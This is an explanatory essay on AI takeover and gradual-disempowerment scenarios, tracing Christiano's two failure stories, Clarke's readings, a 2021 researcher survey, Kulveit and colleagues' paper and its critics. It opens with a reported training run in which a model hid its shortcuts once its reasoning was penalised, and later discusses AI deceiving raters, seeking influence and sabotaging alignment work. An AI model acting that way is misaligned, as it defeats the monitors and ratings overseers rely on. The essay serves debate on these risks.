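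A recent result from Google shows on a small scale how a training penalty can make a measure misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore have made the training look much more successful than it was.

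This supports Christiano's worry that systems can learn to look good to whoever is checking, and is a reason not to rely too heavily on Shah's hope that AI would explain itself in ordinary language. It does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone, wanted power, or would behave this way in projects lasting years. Google could also detect the unmentioned shortcuts, so it had a check that still worked despite the penalty. Ngo would expect people to keep checks of that kind.

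### Clarke's correction and later summary

After the exchange, Clarke wrote a correction saying that many people, including Ngo and Clarke, had misread Part I as a takeover by narrow or non-agentic AI. In fact, the systems in Part I are just as general and agentic as those in Part II. Both parts describe versions of the older worry that AI will gain control of humanity's future, much as humans control what happens to gorillas.

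According to Clarke, the two parts differ in how the systems' goals generalise. In Part II they learn to seek influence and behave well until they no longer need to. In Part I they learn to produce high scores instead of helping people get what they want. Training on human feedback doesn't obviously solve this, because a system may learn to do things that people will rate highly. Christiano had told Ngo, more simply, that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. He expected reality to be a mixture of the two.

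The correction settles what Christiano meant, but it doesn't show that narrow systems are harmless. The comparison of narrow and general AI in Clarke's 2020 post is still useful for asking which future is safer, but a world of narrow systems can no longer be read as a version of Christiano's scenario.

Clarke later wrote a short introductory summary of both parts. It begins with many agentic systems that gradually become more intelligent and general. In Part I, developers train them on goals such as increasing human wealth on paper, although people want real control over resources. In Part II, the systems learn goals unrelated to their training objectives, such as not getting shut down, and seek influence because it helps them achieve those goals.

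In Clarke's 2020 post, the AI systems in Part I do not directly cause human extinction, whereas the summary's version of Part I ends with humanity either extinct or mostly disempowered. The summary also includes only one of the five mechanisms, competitive pressure, which explains why people keep deploying the systems. Clarke says there that humanity can't take its influence back, but doesn't explain why.

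### Can lock-in happen without power-seeking?

A commenter called Mau argued that none of the five mechanisms gives Part I what it requires, a plausible way for misaligned AI to cause existential catastrophe without seeking power. Mau saw no reason why short-term incentives and ambiguity would become much harder to deal with over hundreds of years without power-seeking AI. Mau considered regulatory capture mainly a problem of companies with bad values, which aligning AI with its operators would not fix. Mau agreed that opposition could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but only because it is a form of power-seeking.

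Mau pointed out that depending on AI is not the same as depending on misaligned AI. People who can't live without a technology may still be able to improve it. YouTube, for example, began with a recommendation algorithm that maximised clicks and later changed it to learn from human feedback.

The YouTube example is weaker than it looks because the company replaced one measurable goal with another, and human feedback is the kind of goal Clarke warns about in his correction. In Part I, Christiano also assumes that nobody knows how to build a system that pursues what people want, so people might keep replacing one proxy with another for a long time. Even if they wanted to stop using the systems, they might not manage to agree to stop. Christiano told Filan that opting out could be "a very hard coordination problem" if nothing else was as efficient.

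Clarke's farming case also shows that incentives and dependency can keep a change in place for thousands of years without the technology resisting anyone. But early farmers did not lose control of their future for good, because their descendants could still study the world, invent things and change how they lived. If AI systems left people equally free to do research, people would have centuries to solve alignment, and it is hard to see why they would never succeed. So Mau seems right that these mechanisms alone do not make lock-in permanent. Someone who replied to Mau agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would get locked in, and suggested that without it Part I was more of a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of an education system.

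The hardest case for Mau is one where people never find out that anything is wrong. A police AI might hide crimes because hiding them earned high ratings in training, not because it wanted to keep its position. Power-seeking usually means acquiring control because control helps with almost any goal, so this AI would not be seeking power in the usual sense. But if AI systems shape most of what people know, the effect could be similar, because nobody would try to replace those systems.

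In a separate discussion, another commenter used this point to argue that Part I was more likely than a story about AI scheming for power. Developers already train models on human ratings, which rewards any action that fools the raters, so the argument doesn't need to assume that the AI also plans ahead or wants power. A reader asked whether deception alone could cause a catastrophe, since a chatbot could deceive everyone it talks to without having a plan to take over. The commenter replied that AI would be running most of the economy by then, and that systems that deceived people in ways that gained influence would tend to make more profit. Companies would keep using those systems, even if none of the systems had set out to gain power.

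One researcher in that discussion was not persuaded that fewer assumptions made the story more likely, joking that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens". The researcher argued that a system that never reasons about deceiving people will sometimes ask them for help with a harmful plan, and they will stop it. The researcher put the odds at about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. That number is a guess, but the objection is good. The commenter's story also makes a large assumption, that people will hand most of the economy to systems that regularly mislead them.

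The disagreement affects how researchers might prevent deception. If an AI reasons that deceiving people will work better than honesty, researchers may be able to find that reasoning inside it. The commenter expected something more like human self-deception, where people come to believe a flattering account of themselves and then repeat it sincerely. An AI like this might never think about deceiving anyone, so researchers would have to look for habits of thinking that happen to mislead people.

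## From Clarke's reading to gradual disempowerment

In a 2021 overview of alignment research, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Neel Nanda used Clarke's post to explain why the harm in Part I might last. Companies already pursue profit, which is a poor proxy for the good of society, and Nanda argued that this has not ended in catastrophe because society keeps correcting the proxy, for instance with taxes and laws on pollution. He thought AI might break this process by changing too fast, being too hard to understand, or becoming too entrenched to change. He cited Clarke's examples of entrenchment and added the difficulty of banning social media if society decided it did more harm than good. Mau's point that people can improve a technology without giving it up was partly a reply to this example.

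Nanda found it very unclear whether any of this would amount to an existential catastrophe. The COVID-19 pandemic made him take the idea more seriously, because he saw what he considered obvious mistakes go uncorrected for a long time. He also mentioned a recent survey in which researchers narrowly rated Part I the most plausible threat.

Clarke had helped run that survey. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers approached. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had happened. In their wording of Part I, AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence over the future. They excluded from this scenario cases where Part II or a sudden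 takeover by a single AI also occurred.

The median answers for the five scenarios all fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Part I averaged 18%, just ahead of Part II and the single-AI takeover at 16% each. These are probabilities given that an AI catastrophe has happened. A researcher who put the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10% and gave Part I 18% would put the overall chance of Part I at 1.8%.

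A lead of two points means little, because the researchers disagreed so much. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was 2, on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on fair dice). Readers on the forum LessWrong also noticed that the definition of catastrophe in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, had someone built one. The survey team agreed that the instructions should have been clearer.

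The survey shows that many specialists took Part I about as seriously as the older story of a single AI taking over, even though far fewer people had examined Part I. It went out in August 2020, a month before Clarke's post, so it can't show whether the five mechanisms persuaded anyone.

### Why institutions serve people

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, a much longer argument that people could lose control slowly. A position-paper version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, also in 2025.

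The argument is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government funded by income tax needs its citizens to be healthy and educated enough to work, whether or not it cares about them. If taxes on AI companies' profits can fund it instead, that need disappears. Something similar holds for culture. A movement that taught its followers to stop working and feeding themselves would soon have died out in the past, but it could keep spreading if AI produced both the goods and the messages.

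Votes and purchases would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to weaken too, because a loss in one area makes it harder to correct losses in the others. Suppose citizens ask the state to protect their jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing income on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they grow richer and can spend more the next time. Eventually people might have too few resources to keep themselves alive, which is why the paper counts gradual disempowerment as an existential risk.

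*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the paper by Kulveit and his colleagues as an expansion of Christiano's prediction that humanity could go out with a whimper. The paper resembles Clarke's post even more closely, since Kulveit's group and Clarke both ask why people would fail to reverse the process. This doesn't show that the group drew on Clarke, because both could have reached similar mechanisms by thinking about Christiano's scenario and competition.

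### Clarke's mechanisms and the paper's

Short-term incentives play the same role in both accounts. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who keep people in their jobs to lose out to those who don't, which is the collective action problem Clarke describes.

Clarke imagined regulatory capture as company bosses lobbying regulators who might otherwise have acted for the public. In the paper, regulators also have less reason of their own to act for the public, because the state no longer needs the public's work. This makes lobbying easier, since the government has little to lose by giving in.

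Ambiguity matters less in "Gradual Disempowerment" than in Clarke's reading. Clarke thought people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since all the figures would look good. Kulveit and his colleagues think people might notice the problem and still fail to organise, partly because AI would give states much more influence over what citizens believe and do.

Clarke worried that people would come to depend on AI, while the paper's concern is almost the reverse, that institutions will stop depending on people. Clarke had noticed that most people would no longer be needed, but used this to explain why dependence on AI would be unusually deep.

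The two accounts differ mainly in who prevents correction. In Clarke's, lock-in becomes permanent largely because AI systems mislead people or resist correction. In "Gradual Disempowerment", this can happen without coordinated power-seeking by AI, because companies, officials and ordinary customers who benefit from the systems can resist correction themselves, while the people who object have less and less to bargain with.

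This offers a possible answer to Mau's objection that Part I needs power-seeking AI. The objection holds only if people stay free to replace bad systems. In the paper's scenario, people might know how to build a better system and still be unable to get anyone to use it.

In a footnote, Clarke worries that Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but leaves the matter for another time. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Many of their critics reject this claim. In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important, but notes that people disagree about how serious it is and how it relates to alignment.

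### Who would own everything?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the paper made one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but it did not convince him. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on Marginal Revolution, he asked when humans had ever been in control. He pointed out that any one person has almost no power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen also saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against humans. Chinese and American systems seemed unlikely to work together, and people were already cheaply cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek. He expected AI to stay fairly decentralised, with many human owners and lasting checks and balances.

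The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replied that the argument does not depend on collusion. Suppose one firm lets its AI buy, hire and negotiate by itself, while a rival has a manager approve every decision. The first firm is faster and takes the rival's customers, although no AI system has conspired with another or disobeyed an order.

Mowshowitz is right about collusion, but he also assumes that more and more AI systems will act outside any owner's real control, which he admits is not explicit in the paper. Someone still owns the faster firm, so Cowen's point about ownership stands unless the owners lose their profits or their power to decide how to spend them.

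The researcher Tom Davidson pressed this point in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If human labour becomes worthless, people will stop earning wages, but by default the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson doesn't see why competition would force them to hand over ownership, because an investor who lets an AI manage a portfolio unsupervised still owns the portfolio. If AI systems did earn wages, a rapid increase in the number of systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

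Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, and finds it hard to see how they would then lose it as well. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, which is few enough to reach an agreement. If alignment works, they can have truthful AI that warns them of what is coming. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of whatever those systems had gained. Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

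Most people might notice little difference, since they would lose their influence either way. Davidson also accepts that the paper describes a distinct route to concentrated power, in which markets and cultural change push most people aside without anyone seizing control. But a small ruling group could still change course if it wanted to, so further argument is needed to show that all of humanity would lose power.

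One of the paper's authors suggested where that step might come from. He expected the rule that AI systems have no rights of their own to be the first safeguard to break down, and if AI systems could own property, income would no longer all go to people. The commenter he was answering still wanted a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods.

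Davidson tried to write such a story, with about 20 leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power but are slightly misaligned, and spend some resources on goals of no value to anyone. Customers like systems that flatter them and play down the risks. People who object use AI less, so they fall behind, and a culture develops that defends what everyone else is doing. Davidson compares this version to Christiano's "whimper", though perhaps with somewhat better alignment.

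It is also the version closest to Clarke's Part I, and Davidson doubts that it would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the danger would instead be power-seeking AI. Davidson grants that the middle state might persist, for instance if people solved the technical problem but chose not to make AI truthful.

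### Would aligned AI help people keep control?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people would be disempowered if AI could be made to serve each user faithfully at little extra cost. A worried citizen could ask such a system what was likely to happen and what to do about it. If people needed to act together, their systems could help them do so. Greenblatt noted that Vanessa Kosoy and Christiano had made similar arguments. He was also somewhat sceptical of the paper's account of what would happen without alignment, and thought it differed in important ways from a failure in which people get what they measure.

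The paper's authors replied that even a fully aligned personal AI might not be enough, partly because most AI is developed and used by companies, states and other institutions, which serve people less well than they seem to. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry helps citizens only as far as the ministry does. One reply gave the example of a wise and harmless AI that tells its user the government needs massive reform, then adds that it unfortunately can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government. David Duvenaud, another co-author, has argued that governments would probably keep the most capable models for themselves and not let citizens have AI that could organise a coup or an effective protest.

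These replies mostly reject Greenblatt's assumption that citizens have capable AI on their side. Duvenaud expects that they won't. If Greenblatt's reasoning holds given his assumption, and Duvenaud is right that the assumption will fail, the danger depends heavily on who gets aligned AI and what they are allowed to do with it. Making capable personal AI widely available would then greatly reduce the danger.

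Some people might also ignore good advice. One commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. A faithful AI might respect someone's wish not to question a cherished belief, even as that person heads for ruin. Kulveit had a related worry that people's values conflict with one another, and that an AI trying to work out what they really want could reach almost any conclusion.

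Another commenter answered with an argument Christiano had once made about people who care little for the long term. People who ignore their AI lose influence while those who listen to it keep theirs, so humanity's influence falls once instead of declining endlessly. If only 1% of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold. That enormous loss resembles the world Clarke thought Christiano had in mind, where humanity can use only 1% of the universe's resources. It is very different from the paper's worst case, in which people may not survive.

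### Later critiques and early measurements

A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), tries to set out the path to disempowerment more exactly. In its flowchart, more capable AI leads to wider use, which displaces people from paid work until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy is then to manage how AI enters society and to meet people's basic needs. A guaranteed income could break this chain, but it would not address the political half of the paper's argument. A state that supports citizens whose work it doesn't need has less reason to listen to them, and could later cut the payments.

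The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts overstate technology's power over events and understate people's. In his view, Kulveit and his colleagues describe the feedback that worsens the danger but leave out the feedback that would limit it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. Their expectations can also change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off a social upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

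Jedlička's criticism also applies to Clarke, whose historical cases all ended with something bad becoming entrenched. The ozone treaty is a good example of the corrective feedback Jedlička has in mind. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and explain why resistance might fail. Jedlička gives good reasons not to assume it would fail, but he doesn't show that it would succeed, and a major conflict over AI could leave people with less control than before.

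There is little direct evidence on how AI affects people's control over their own lives. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Douglas and Duvenaud, published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave users with a distorted picture of reality, value judgements that weren't really their own, or plans that went against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for this, though the rate was higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. This potential had become more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

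The ratings matter most for Part I. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could unintentionally weaken its users' judgement and would see no sign of this in the ratings. However, the study measured the potential for harm within conversations and did not follow users afterwards. It also can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments.

Duvenaud has described plans for an index that would track how much control people are losing. The share of national income that goes to employees' pay and benefits is already a rough indicator for the economy. In the United States this share has been declining since around 2000, long before companies could use AI to replace many workers. If AI were replacing workers, the paper's argument implies that the share would fall further, but high profits or weaker bargaining power could also lower it, and nobody has settled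 how much AI has contributed so far. The share is also a poor measure of whether the economy could do without people, because workers could receive a smaller part of the income while companies and government offices still needed them just as much.
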